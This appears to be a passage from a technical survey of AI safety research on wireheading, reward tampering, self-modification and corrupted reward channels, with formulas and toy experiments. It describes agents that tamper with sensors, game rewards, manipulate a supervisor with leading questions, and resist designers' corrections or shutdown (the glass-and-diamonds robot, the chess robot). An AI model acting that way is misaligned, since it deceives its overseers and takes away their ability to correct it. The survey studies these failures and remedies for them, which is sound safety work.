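The case of retribution shows that the argument doesn't imply that the agent values keeping its goal for its own sake. The agent changes its goal because doing so better serves its present goal, as Schmidhuber's inequality also requires.

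Omohundro's premise that advanced systems will have a utility function to guard is open to doubt. He relies on the expected utility theorem, under which an agent can be exploited if it doesn't act as if it were maximising some expected utility. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy travelling in circles. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem does not imply that an AI will be driven to become a utility maximiser, and that real agents can only approximate one. Omohundro's partial answer is that competitors push an agent to fix only the weaknesses they currently exploit, whereas a self-improving system would look for all its possible weaknesses and remove them if doing so did not take too many resources. But some systems may lose so little from their inconsistencies that they keep them, and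 his argument supports no firm prediction about those systems.

Omohundro also considers wireheading. A chess robot will contain some register that records how many games it has won. If its utility function is "make this register as big as possible", the robot can increase the register without playing chess. In his paper, Omohundro calls such false success counterfeit utility. In the talk, he says the problem disappears if the utility function describes what the designers want to happen in the world, but he does not explain how to write such a function for a machine that knows the world only through its sensors.

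### Three ways to score a future

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) expresses the difference between pursuing a reward signal and pursuing a goal in formulas. Let $h_{<k}$ be the history of actions and observations before step $k$, and let $h$ be a complete history up to the last step $m$. Each agent below picks the action $a_k$ that maximises the expression beside it. The probability $P$ covers the agent's later actions as well as its observations.

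| Agent | What it maximises |
|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | $\sum_h P(h \mid h_{<k}a_k)\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ |
| Observation-utility agent | $\sum_h P(h \mid h_{<k}a_k)\,U(h)$ |
| Value learner | $\sum_h P(h \mid h_{<k}a_k)\sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$ |

In the rocks and diamonds world, a diamond that reaches the goal area at step 5 of 20 earns a total reward of 16. Suppose the robot could instead overwrite its reward with 1 at all 20 steps. The reward maximiser overwrites the signal because 20 is more than 16. An observation-utility agent whose $U$ counts the steps with a diamond in place fetches the diamond, because that plan scores 16 and overwriting the reward scores 0.

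The observation-utility agent picks the plan with the highest score, but it is not a reward maximiser, because its plans do not aim to raise the score itself. If it considers a plan to alter the memory cell that holds the value of $U$, it scores that plan with its current $U$, and the score is 0 because the plan produces no diamonds.

The value learner does not know the correct utility function, so it considers many candidates and weighs each by $P(U \mid h)$, its probability given the history. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to bring its owner a sandwich, either at home or at work. The correct utility function depends on where the owner is, so the drone should update its utility function when it finds out. To choose an action, the drone scores each possible future with the probabilities it would hold in that future. This makes the value learner a partial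 exception to the rule of judging by the present goal, because only its method of learning stays fixed.

Writing the goal as $U(h)$ doesn't by itself prevent tampering. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also scores histories, but it still uses the delusion box because its utility function depends only on observations. Dewey's $U$ can depend on actions as well, so it could give a low score to a history in which the robot holds a photograph in front of the camera just before diamonds appear. But either the designers have to foresee every such trick, or the agent needs a general way to work out from its history what is really happening.

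### Model first, utility second

In 2012 Hibbard proposed a general method in which the agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then applies its utility function to the state of the world according to that model. He compares this to how he thinks about his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he concludes that they are happy from that belief rather than from what he can currently see.

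In symbols, the agent picks the single most probable model $q_0$ and then averages over the hidden states $z$ that the model allows:

$$q_0=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q),\qquad u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

The prior $\rho(q)$ favours short models, and $P(h\mid q)$ measures how well a model explains the history.

The shorter of Hibbard's two examples involves a hidden variable $s$, which is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, and then the environment sets it at random again. At each step the agent guesses the next value of $s$, and it earns 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. It normally observes $s$, but it also has a simple delusion box made of two further actions, $b$ and $c$:

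$$o_t = \begin{cases} c_t & \text{if } b_t \text{ is true}\\ s_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent first learns how the world works during a training period. It finds that it can change its observation $o$ for a step or two by setting $b$ to true, but the old value comes back when it stops. Something other than $o$ must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for $s$. After training, the agent switches to its permanent utility function. Hibbard describes the goal as matching "the environment variable that is observed", and the agent finds that $s$ fits this description.

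If the agent leaves the box off, it can predict $s$ with certainty on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages $(1+1+1+0.5)/4 = 0.875$. If it keeps the box on, it loses track of $s$ and averages 0.5, so it has no reason to do so. A similar agent that earned 1 for matching $o$ instead of $s$ would keep the box on, because it could set $o$ to whatever it had just guessed and score 1 at every step.

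Hibbard's agent avoids the box only because it needs information. One observation after each random draw lets it predict the next three values, so it could leave the box on for the other three steps without losing anything. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. Such an agent may ignore or distort its observations, but it cannot raise its score by doing so.

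Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a proof for a broad class of agents. The method also requires designers to know something about the environment in advance. A goal such as "1 when John Smith is healthy" works only if the agent's model contains things that fit the descriptions of both John Smith and his health. If nothing fits, the agent either fails or keeps searching.

He also proved that an agent with a sound utility function would not swap it for one that would let it delude itself, provided that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate and changes itself only for a strict improvement, and that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. Suppose, for contradiction, that some other policy were worth more. At some later point, that policy would have to make a choice worth more, by the present utility function, than the original policy's choice.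 This is impossible because the original policy is defined as always making the choice worth most.

Because the condition requires strict improvement, the agent stays the same whenever there is a tie. Even an agent that did not understand what self-modification would do to it could therefore satisfy the proof's conditions.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, dropped this condition and compared three ways of valuing a plan. At each step, their agent chooses an ordinary action $\check a_t$ and its utility function for the next step, so that $a_t = (\check a_t, u_{t+1})$. They deliberately exaggerate the agent's power by allowing it any modification at any time. If such an agent leaves its goal alone, an agent with fewer opportunities to change it should too.

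Let $h'$ be the history after the action and the observation that follows it, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which makes each step count a little less than the one before. The three values of an action are

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\big]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}(h') + \gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h')\big]\\
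Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}(h') + \gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big].
\end{aligned}$$

$V$ is the value of everything that comes later. The subscript $t$ means that the present utility function scores the later steps too. The superscript is the policy the agent expects to choose its later actions, either its present policy $\pi$ or the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that will result from the change it is about to make.

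Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose, for illustration, that $\gamma = 0.9$ and that serious play earns an average of 0.5 per step by the original utility function. After the switch, the agent no longer cares which moves it makes, and its play earns 0.1 per step by that same function.

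| Agent | Value it gives to switching | Value it gives to not switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ | $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$ | It switches |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | It may do either |
| Realistic | $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1/(1-0.9) = 1.4$ | 5 | It refuses |

**The hedonistic agent** scores each step with the utility function it will have by then. Since no utility function can return more than 1, no plan can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and switching to a utility function that always returns 1 reaches this limit. The theorem on hedonistic agents therefore holds for any original goal and any history. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving, to stop anyone from changing its utility function back. Everitt and colleagues say it might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down, and they leave open which outcome to expect.

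**The ignorant agent** scores the future with its present utility function but expects to go on acting as it does now, even if it modifies itself. A theorem about this agent shows that two plans that differ only in a self-modification have exactly the same value. The agent therefore has no incentive to type the command or to avoid typing it, and it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers typically get this kind of agent if they assume its actions can never affect the agent itself.

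**The realistic agent** also scores the future with its present utility function, but it correctly predicts how its modified self would act. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will make choices that are just as good by the original utility function. At each step, the proof assumes that the current policy is optimal but installs a successor that would choose badly after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, installing that successor has a lower expected value than keeping the original policy. This contradicts the assumption that the current policy is optimal.

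This improves on Hibbard's result because the agent can break ties in any way. It may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but no rewrite it makes will lead it to serve the original goal less well. The guarantee covers only situations the agent can reach by following its own choices, so a later policy may contain absurd instructions for situations that will never arise.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do, which a real agent would have to learn. A larger gap is that the chess agent's original utility function is just the latest reward. As Everitt and colleagues point out, a realistic agent will keep that function but may still reprogram the chess interface to report a win at every move. An agent needs something like Hibbard's model-based utility as well as realistic foresight, because preserving a goal is of little use if the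 goal refers only to a number the agent can fake.

### Where the present goal comes from

All of these designs assume that somebody has written down the right utility function. With Hibbard's method, designers describe only the objects they care about, but they still have to say what should happen to those objects. The value learner can avoid this assumption by starting with many candidate goals and learning which one is correct.

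This works only if the designers build the learning into the standard the agent uses to judge its plans. If they instead give the agent a utility function and plan to replace it as the agent learns more, a realistic agent will judge the replacement by its current function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Nothing needs replacing in Dewey's formula, because $P(U \mid h)$ already specifies how the agent should respond to new evidence.

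But the value learner may have a motive to influence what it learns. Suppose the warehouse robot doesn't know whether its supervisor wants diamonds or rocks in the goal area, and considers both equally likely. It can deliver four diamonds or ten rocks. If it asks her openly, it expects to score $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7$. If it asks a leading question that always makes her answer "rocks", and takes her answer at face value, it expects to score 10, so it asks the leading question.

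The fault lies in the rule for $P(U \mid h)$. The leading question produces the same answer whatever she wants, so the answer reveals nothing. Under a better rule, the two candidates would stay equally likely, and delivering ten rocks would be worth only $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. The robot would then do better to ask openly. Armstrong (2015) called the problem "motivated value selection", showed when it arises for certain types of agent, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it entirely.

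### Goals that lose their meaning

A utility function about the world has to be stated in terms of some model of the world, and a learning agent may replace that model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function refers to temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

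De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one and then applying the old utility function. The translation $\phi$ can be uncertain, so it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. He looks for the $\phi$, and a translation in the other direction, that make the two models agree best. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The models should also agree on what the agent will see. He measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution departs from another.

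He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. His program searched for a translation in ten runs from random starting points, and the best one matched the places like this:

| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor |
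|---|---|
| First (left end) | First (left end) |
| Second | Second |
| Third (middle) | Second or third, with a probability of about one half each |
| Fourth | Third |
| Fifth (right end) | Fourth (right end) |

The old goal gives a utility of 1 to the right-hand end of the old corridor and 0 to everywhere else, so the translated goal does the same for the new corridor, as common sense would suggest.

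Other goals translate less cleanly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, the same translation would give the fourth new place a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. This result is definite, but it is hard to say whether the designers would have wanted it.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and for agents that keep the same sensors and motors, and it takes too much computation for large models. He notes that AIXI's goal never loses its meaning, because it refers only to the reward channel, which stays the same however much AIXI's picture of the world changes. But he rejects that solution because the reward is only a proxy for what the designers want, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Designers therefore face a trade-off, since a goal about the world discourages tampering but may lose its meaning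 when the agent's picture of the world changes. Researchers later worked on the harder problem of giving an agent a stable reference to human values.

### Wrong models and wrong goals

An agent that scores the world through its model can go wrong even if its goal keeps its meaning. Hibbard notes that random events during training might coincide with one of the agent's actions, so that the agent learns a connection that doesn't exist. A worse error is possible in his hidden-variable example. If the agent never tried the delusion box during training, it might treat its observation $o$ and the variable $s$ as the same thing. It could then set $o$ to match its guesses and believe it was scoring 1 at every step, when it was right only half the time.

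Hibbard answers that the agent should train until its predictions are accurate and, in many real settings, keep learning afterwards. But an agent that protects its goal may not keep learning. Agents that always take the action they expect to be best may explore too little to discover their mistakes. A common remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random. These random actions usually lower the expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring, as Everitt and colleagues observe. It then keeps any errors left in its model.

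Realistic agents also protect goals that are wrong. Suppose the robot's utility function mistakenly counts glass as diamonds, and the warehouse holds four diamonds and six pieces of glass. The designers notice the mistake and want to install a corrected function. The present function assigns 4 to a future in which the robot accepts the correction and 10 to one in which it refuses, so the robot has a reason to avoid the designers or block the update. Similarly, Omohundro expects a chess robot to resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while off.

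In Everitt and colleagues' formal model, only the agent can change its utility function, so the model does not cover changes made by others. But they expect a realistic agent to resist such changes, and they list this resistance as its main risk. The ignorant agent would have no motive to resist, because it does not foresee that a new utility function would change its behaviour. An agent that understands self-modification well enough not to ruin its goal also understands why it should stop its designers from repairing that goal.

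A value learner has more reason to cooperate if it treats the designers' correction as evidence about what they want. Whether it does depends on the rule for $P(U \mid h)$. The designers have to get that rule right at the start, because the agent will judge any later change to it by the rule it already has.

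## Learning when some rewards are false, 2016 and 2017

Most of the arguments so far concern what an ideal agent would want if it understood what tampering would do. A learner has a more basic problem because it knows its goal only through the rewards it receives. If some of those are false, it may pursue the wrong goal without ever intending to tamper. In 2016 and 2017, researchers began to study what a learner can find out from partly false rewards.

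### Reward as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed an agent that treats reward as evidence about what its designers want. Like Dewey's value learner, it weighs many candidate utility functions. Its evidence is an ordinary reward signal, so people can steer it by rewarding what they like.

In their model, the agent takes one action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. Someone who knows the correct utility function $u^*$ looks at the state and sends the reward $u^*(s)$. The agent receives

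$$r = d_s(u^*(s)),$$

where $d_s$ describes what the agent's sensors do to the reward in that state. Intact sensors leave the number alone. If the agent has set them to show 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the person sent.

The agent holds two sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of receiving reward $r$ in state $s$, including the effects of any tampering. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the correct utility function. $C$ also yields a prediction of its own: $C(r \mid s)$ is the total probability of the candidates that assign $r$ to $s$. To value an action, the agent averages over the states it might lead to, the rewards it might then receive, and the utility functions that would still be possible after each reward:

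$$V(a)=\sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\sum_{r} B(r \mid s)\sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r).$$

An agent that uses this formula alone still tampers like any reward maximiser. Once it has received $r$, it keeps only the candidates with $u(s)=r$, so $V(a)$ equals the expected reward.

Everitt and Hutter show the fault with a chess agent that considers two utility functions. Losing is worth −1 under the first, which has probability 2/3, and 1 under the second, which has probability 1/3. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to show 1, the reward rules out the first function. The agent then concludes that losing was right and scores 1, more than the 0 it would get from a neutral position. The leading question in the warehouse also steered the evidence towards the goal that is easier to satisfy.

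Their remedy is to restrict the agent to actions that are "consistency preserving". In every state such an action might lead to, the two predictions have to match:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r.$$

After a loss, $C$ assigns a probability of 1/3 to a reward of 1. If the agent sets the sensor to show 1, $B$ assigns that reward a probability of 1, so the agent is not allowed to choose that action. Losing with an intact sensor has an expected value of $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1) = -\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

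Everitt and Hutter prove that for every permitted action the value reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The reward $r$ no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. The agent can still learn from the rewards it actually receives, but it can't plan on the evidence shifting in a particular direction. In their comparison, you learn that there is milk in the fridge when you see it, not when you decide to look.

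The designers never have to list which actions count as tampering, which is the main attraction of the method. But the result needs three assumptions:

- $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensors are intact.
- At least one action passes the test.
- The reward arrives intact unless the agent deliberately interferes with it.

How to make $B$ and $C$ agree is an open question. One suggestion is to work out $C$ from $B$ in a few states where the designers know that the sensors are intact. A toy experiment had ten candidate utility functions, seven levels of reward and 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. Two well-chosen states were enough to work out $C$. A reward maximiser always chose the sensor setting that showed the maximum reward. Under most parameter settings, only states with an intact sensor passed the test for the restricted agent.

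The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also gives little protection if one of the candidate goals is "whatever number my sensor shows", because tampering satisfies that goal directly and every reward the agent could receive is consistent with it.

The third assumption matters most for a learner, since it excludes false rewards that the agent did nothing to cause.

### Rewards that go wrong in ordinary systems

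Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed tampering as one of several ways a reward can fail, many of which don't require a highly intelligent agent. They noted that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, "must be computed somewhere", for example in a sensor or a set of transistors. No implementation of an objective is perfectly faithful, because some sequences of actions physically replace it. They thought tampering was especially hard to avoid, and especially worrying when a person supplies the reward, since the agent then has a reason to coerce or harm that person.

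An agent can also receive a false reward because it sees only part of its goal. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn that reward by closing its eyes. In principle, some reward function of the robot's actions and observations always matches the real objective, but it often depends on such a long history that nobody could use it.

Their proposed remedies were preliminary, and several have an obvious cost:

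- Designers could penalise a plan to replace the reward function before the agent carries it out, much like the designs that judge plans by the present goal.
- They could train the reward function in advance and then freeze it. The agent can't influence it, but nobody can improve it either.
- They could combine several rewards, which helps unless one trick fools them all.
- They could leave a weakness in place as a trip wire and stop any agent that exploits it. A capable agent might recognise the trap and misbehave elsewhere.

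Amodei and colleagues also noted that work on the problem had been mostly theoretical, and suggested adding delusion boxes to ordinary training environments.

### A Markov decision process with false rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put these failures into one model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process. It is an MDP with finitely many states and with rewards between 0 and 1, plus one extra function. Each state $s$ has an intended reward $\dot R(s)$, which they call the true reward. A corruption function $C$ (unrelated to the beliefs $C$ above) turns it into the reward the agent observes:

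$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. $C_s$ returns 1 in the shower, whatever the intended reward is, and returns the intended reward unchanged everywhere else. A state is corrupt if its observed reward differs from its intended reward.

The model includes only the fact that the rewards differ, not the reason, so it covers gaming as well as tampering. Everitt and colleagues include the example of a boat-racing agent that scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets but lost every race.

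They judge an agent by its regret, the intended reward it loses by not knowing which world it is in. If $\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$ is the total intended reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in world $\mu$ up to time $t$, then

$$\text{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t)=\max_{\pi'}\dot G_t(\mu,\pi',t)-\dot G_t(\mu,\pi,t).$$

A policy's worst-case regret for a class of worlds $\mathcal M$ is its largest regret in any of those worlds. False reward does not reduce regret, however much of it the agent collects.

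### The impossibility theorem

Suppose the agent can rule nothing out, so that $\mathcal M$ contains every possible intended reward function combined with every possible corruption function. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy $\pi$ then satisfies

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,t)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\check\pi}\text{Reg}(\mathcal M,\check\pi,t).$$

However clever the agent, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

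The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. The mirror world reverses the intended rewards, so that a state worth $x$ becomes worth $1-x$, and changes the corruption function to cancel the reversal. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its intended rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 1 at each step, and to $t$ over $t$ steps.

In a world where the best policy earns 10 over ten steps and the worst earns 0, an agent that earns 8 has a regret of 2. In the mirror world the same behaviour earns 2, the best policy again earns 10, and the regret is 8. The two regrets always add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. Applying this argument to the world with the widest gap between the best and worst policies gives the theorem.

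The household robot can suspect that the reward it gets from the shower is false. But if it bakes cakes instead, the cake reward might be the false one, and the robot can't tell from its observations which is false.

### A false reward that no data exposes

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a few trustworthy states may not help at all. Suppose the warehouse robot can stay in any of three places. The designers have checked the reward at the charging dock and the sorting table, and the robot has this information. The corner by the window gives the maximum reward, either because work there really is worth that much or because glare from the window causes a false camera reading.

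| Place | Observed reward | Intended reward if there is no glare | Intended reward if there is glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging dock | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sorting table | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot observes 0.2, 0.8 and 1 in both cases, so if it initially assigns a 10 per cent probability to glare, no number of visits will change that probability. It values the corner at $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$ and stays there. If there is glare, it loses 0.8 of intended reward at every step.

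This robot uses the observed reward as evidence instead of trying to maximise it. It still goes wrong, because its only evidence about the corner is the reward it observes there.

Everitt and colleagues prove a stronger result. They limit the number of corrupt states to some $q$ greater than 1 and assume an easy world, where the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and high rewards are common. In some classes of such worlds, an agent that maximises observed reward and one that uses it as evidence for the intended reward both still do badly. If the designers have left $n$ states unsecured, each agent's average regret per step approaches $1-1/n$, or 0.9 when $n$ is ten. (For the second agent, the proof requires that its initial beliefs lead it to prefer one state to all others after exploring.) The state an agent prefers may be corrupt, and an observer with the agent's data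 could not tell whether it is.

### Reports from elsewhere

With decoupled feedback, the agent can learn about a state without being in it. While in state $s$, it gets a report on a randomly drawn state $s'$. The report gives $\hat R_s(s')$, the reward of $s'$ as observed from $s$, or a blank if $s'$ cannot be observed from $s$. In the warehouse, a supervisor at the charging dock could tell the robot what work in the corner is worth. Glare in the corner does not affect what she says at the dock, so one report is enough for the robot to learn the value of that work.

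The general result assumes that some states are safe, meaning that everything the agent observes from them is correct, and that at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. The agent can then learn every intended reward in a finite expected time if each state $s'$ meets at least one of two conditions:

- The agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from a safe state.
- It can observe the reward of $s'$ from more than $2q$ states.

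The second condition works by majority vote. If at most one state is corrupt, three observations are enough, because at least two of them are correct and therefore agree. With two corrupt states, the agent needs five. Once an agent that uses reward as evidence can learn the intended rewards, its average regret falls to zero.

The proof guarantees success but gives only a loose bound on the time needed. It assumes the agent explores at random, and it bounds the expected time by $4D|\mathcal A|^{2D}|\mathcal S|^3$, where $D$ measures how long it takes to cross the world and $|\mathcal A|$ and $|\mathcal S|$ are the numbers of actions and states. For a grid of 25 tiles with five actions, this comes to about $8\times10^{16}$ steps, far more than an agent that explored sensibly would need.

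Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the conditions only if no state is corrupt, because the agent observes each state's reward only from that state. Learning values from stories does better, since people can tell a story about any situation almost anywhere. A form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which Amodei and colleagues had discussed, also does better. The agent occasionally receives a careful human evaluation, which could happen in the laboratory, where the designers can secure the channel. Later researchers turned decoupled feedback into a model with explicit queries and a training algorithm.

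Learning by watching a person is a borderline case, because the person's actions mostly give information about nearby states. Everitt and colleagues construct a world of two states in which the agent always sees the person trying to stay in the second. The person may prefer that state, or the agent may be misperceiving the person's attempts to leave. The agent would see the same movements either way, and the first state offers no evidence. An agent that considers misperception less likely will stay in the second state permanently. This example is more contrived than the shower example, so agents that learn this way may be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learners.

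### Choosing at random among good states

When an agent cannot learn about a state's reward from other states, Everitt and colleagues use quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor (2016). A quantilising agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there.

With $\delta=0.8$, the warehouse robot would choose between the sorting table and the corner with equal probability. On average, it would earn 0.4 instead of 0 if there is glare, and 0.9 instead of 1 if there is none.

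The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Suppose $N$ states pass the threshold and at most $q$ are corrupt. The agent picks an honest one with probability at least $1-q/N$ and then earns at least $\delta$ per step. Everitt and colleagues also assume that high rewards are common, so that $N$ is at least $(1-\delta)|\mathcal S|$. The average regret is therefore at most

$$1-\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|\mathcal S|}\right).$$

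A high threshold secures a better reward but leaves fewer honest states to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}$, which gives

$$\text{average regret}\;\le\;1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}\right)^2.$$

With one corrupt state in a thousand, the bound is about 0.06. With one in 25, it is 0.36.

Randomness helps because a maximiser seeks the highest reward, and inflated rewards are likely to be among the highest. It would not help if corrupt states were scattered without any pattern. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in robot control. As the number of candidate actions grew, a system that chose the top-scoring one increasingly favoured actions with overoptimistic scores. One remedy tested in the paper spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates.

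The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. If a hundred actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to an uncorrupted state, an agent that picks actions at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt one. A quantiliser picks at random between the two states, so it ends up in the corrupt one half the time.

Everitt and colleagues extend quantilisation to worlds where the agent has to keep moving, but the guarantee is often weak there and the algorithm is impractical. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilisation to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten, and calls the approach appealing but far from satisfactory. The bound holds only on average, and an agent that happens to pick a corrupt state stays in it.

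### Results on a small grid

Everitt and colleagues tested these agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but an intended reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had an observed and intended reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. They compared the quantiliser with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action. One version of Q-learning acted at random a tenth of the time, and a "softmax" version chose actions with higher estimates more often. The table gives the average observed reward, followed by the average intended reward, after a million steps in each of 100 runs.

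| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 / 0.01 | 0.92 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67 / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.66 / 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.84 / 0.38 | 0.93 / 0.59 | 0.92 / 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.94 / 0.13 | 0.93 / 0.62 | 0.93 / 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.8$ | 0.98 / 0.05 | 0.94 / 0.50 | 0.92 / 0.77 |

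Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, but judged by observed rewards alone, it looked about as good as the quantiliser.

The quantiliser's intended reward varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for $\delta=0.2$ and four goal tiles, as expected of an agent that settles on either a good tile or the bad one. With a single goal tile and $\delta=0.8$, the quantiliser did hardly better than softmax. Its regret was about 0.85, well above the 0.36 in the theorem. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires at least five of the 25 tiles to be worth 0.8 or more, and none of the three grids had that many.

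### What the remedies have to assume

Both remedies depend on facts about the corruption that the agent can't learn from its rewards. Decoupled feedback requires safe states or a limit on the number of corrupt ones. With quantilisation, the agent doesn't need to know which states are corrupt, but corrupt states must be rare and good states plentiful. If every state could be corrupt, even decoupled feedback would fail, because the agent couldn't distinguish a world where all the reports were correct from one where they were all wrong in the same way.

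Everitt and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that every remedy has to assume something, so they set out to state precisely how observed and intended rewards are related. They considered assuming that the two never differ by more than a small amount, but all their examples violate that assumption.

Everitt and colleagues defend the assumption behind decoupled feedback as natural for faulty sensors. A short circuit in the shower affects the reward the robot receives there, but not what it is told about the shower when it is in the laboratory. The defence is weaker when the person giving the feedback is mistaken. A supervisor who thinks glass is diamond will give the same wrong answer everywhere, and a majority vote will confirm it. Everitt and colleagues suggest analysing such errors under different assumptions and recommend combining several sources of feedback. They add that quantilisation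 works the same way whatever the cause of the corruption.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes instead that intended reward changes gradually between neighbouring states, while false rewards stand out as spikes. The algorithm ranks states by how sharply their rewards clash with those of other states, then marks them as corrupt, starting with the worst, until no clashes remain. It then cautiously estimates the reward of each corrupt state from those of the uncorrupted states. On two small grids, a standard learner collected an observed reward of 73 but an intended reward of only 48. With the algorithm, both figures were 64, the best possible intended reward, though training took about twice as many episodes as with uncorrupted rewards. The method would miss a false reward that rose gradually across neighbouring states.

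All these results also assume that the agent knows which state it is in and that the corruption function stays fixed. Everitt and colleagues list both as open problems and give the delusion box as an example of an agent changing the corruption function through its own actions. Such an agent might corrupt a state the designers made safe, or push the number of corrupt states above $q$.

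## The search for a theory of agents inside their world, 2017 to 2025

Everitt and colleagues' remedies work only if the designers can guarantee something about the world, such as a place where the reward is always correct. In the same period, other researchers treated tampering as one of several failures that appear when a theory built for agents outside their world is applied to agents inside it.

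*Embedded Agency* illustrates another of these failures with an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The agent knows its own source code and chooses by searching for proofs. It takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so earns more than taking the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10. Suppose there were a proof of the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing." The agent would find the proof and take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true because the agent gets $5, and the second half would be true because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which this can be proved is itself provable. So an agent that searches for long enough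 finds the proof and takes the $5.

This matters for tampering because designs that judge plans by the agent's present goal assume the agent can work out what each plan would lead to. An agent that can predict its own choice may get this wrong for the plans it doesn't choose. Demski and Garrabrant argue that researchers have the wrong basic concepts of agency, and that it would be bad to build powerful systems while still holding them. They don't claim that a real system will misjudge unchosen plans in exactly this way.

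### An easy problem and a hard one

In 2017, Abram Demski divided the problem of tampering in two, under the heading "stable pointers to value".

The easy problem is to stop an agent from seizing its own reward signal. Demski's solution is to have the agent evaluate each plan's expected results with its current utility function, as Dewey's observation-utility agents do.

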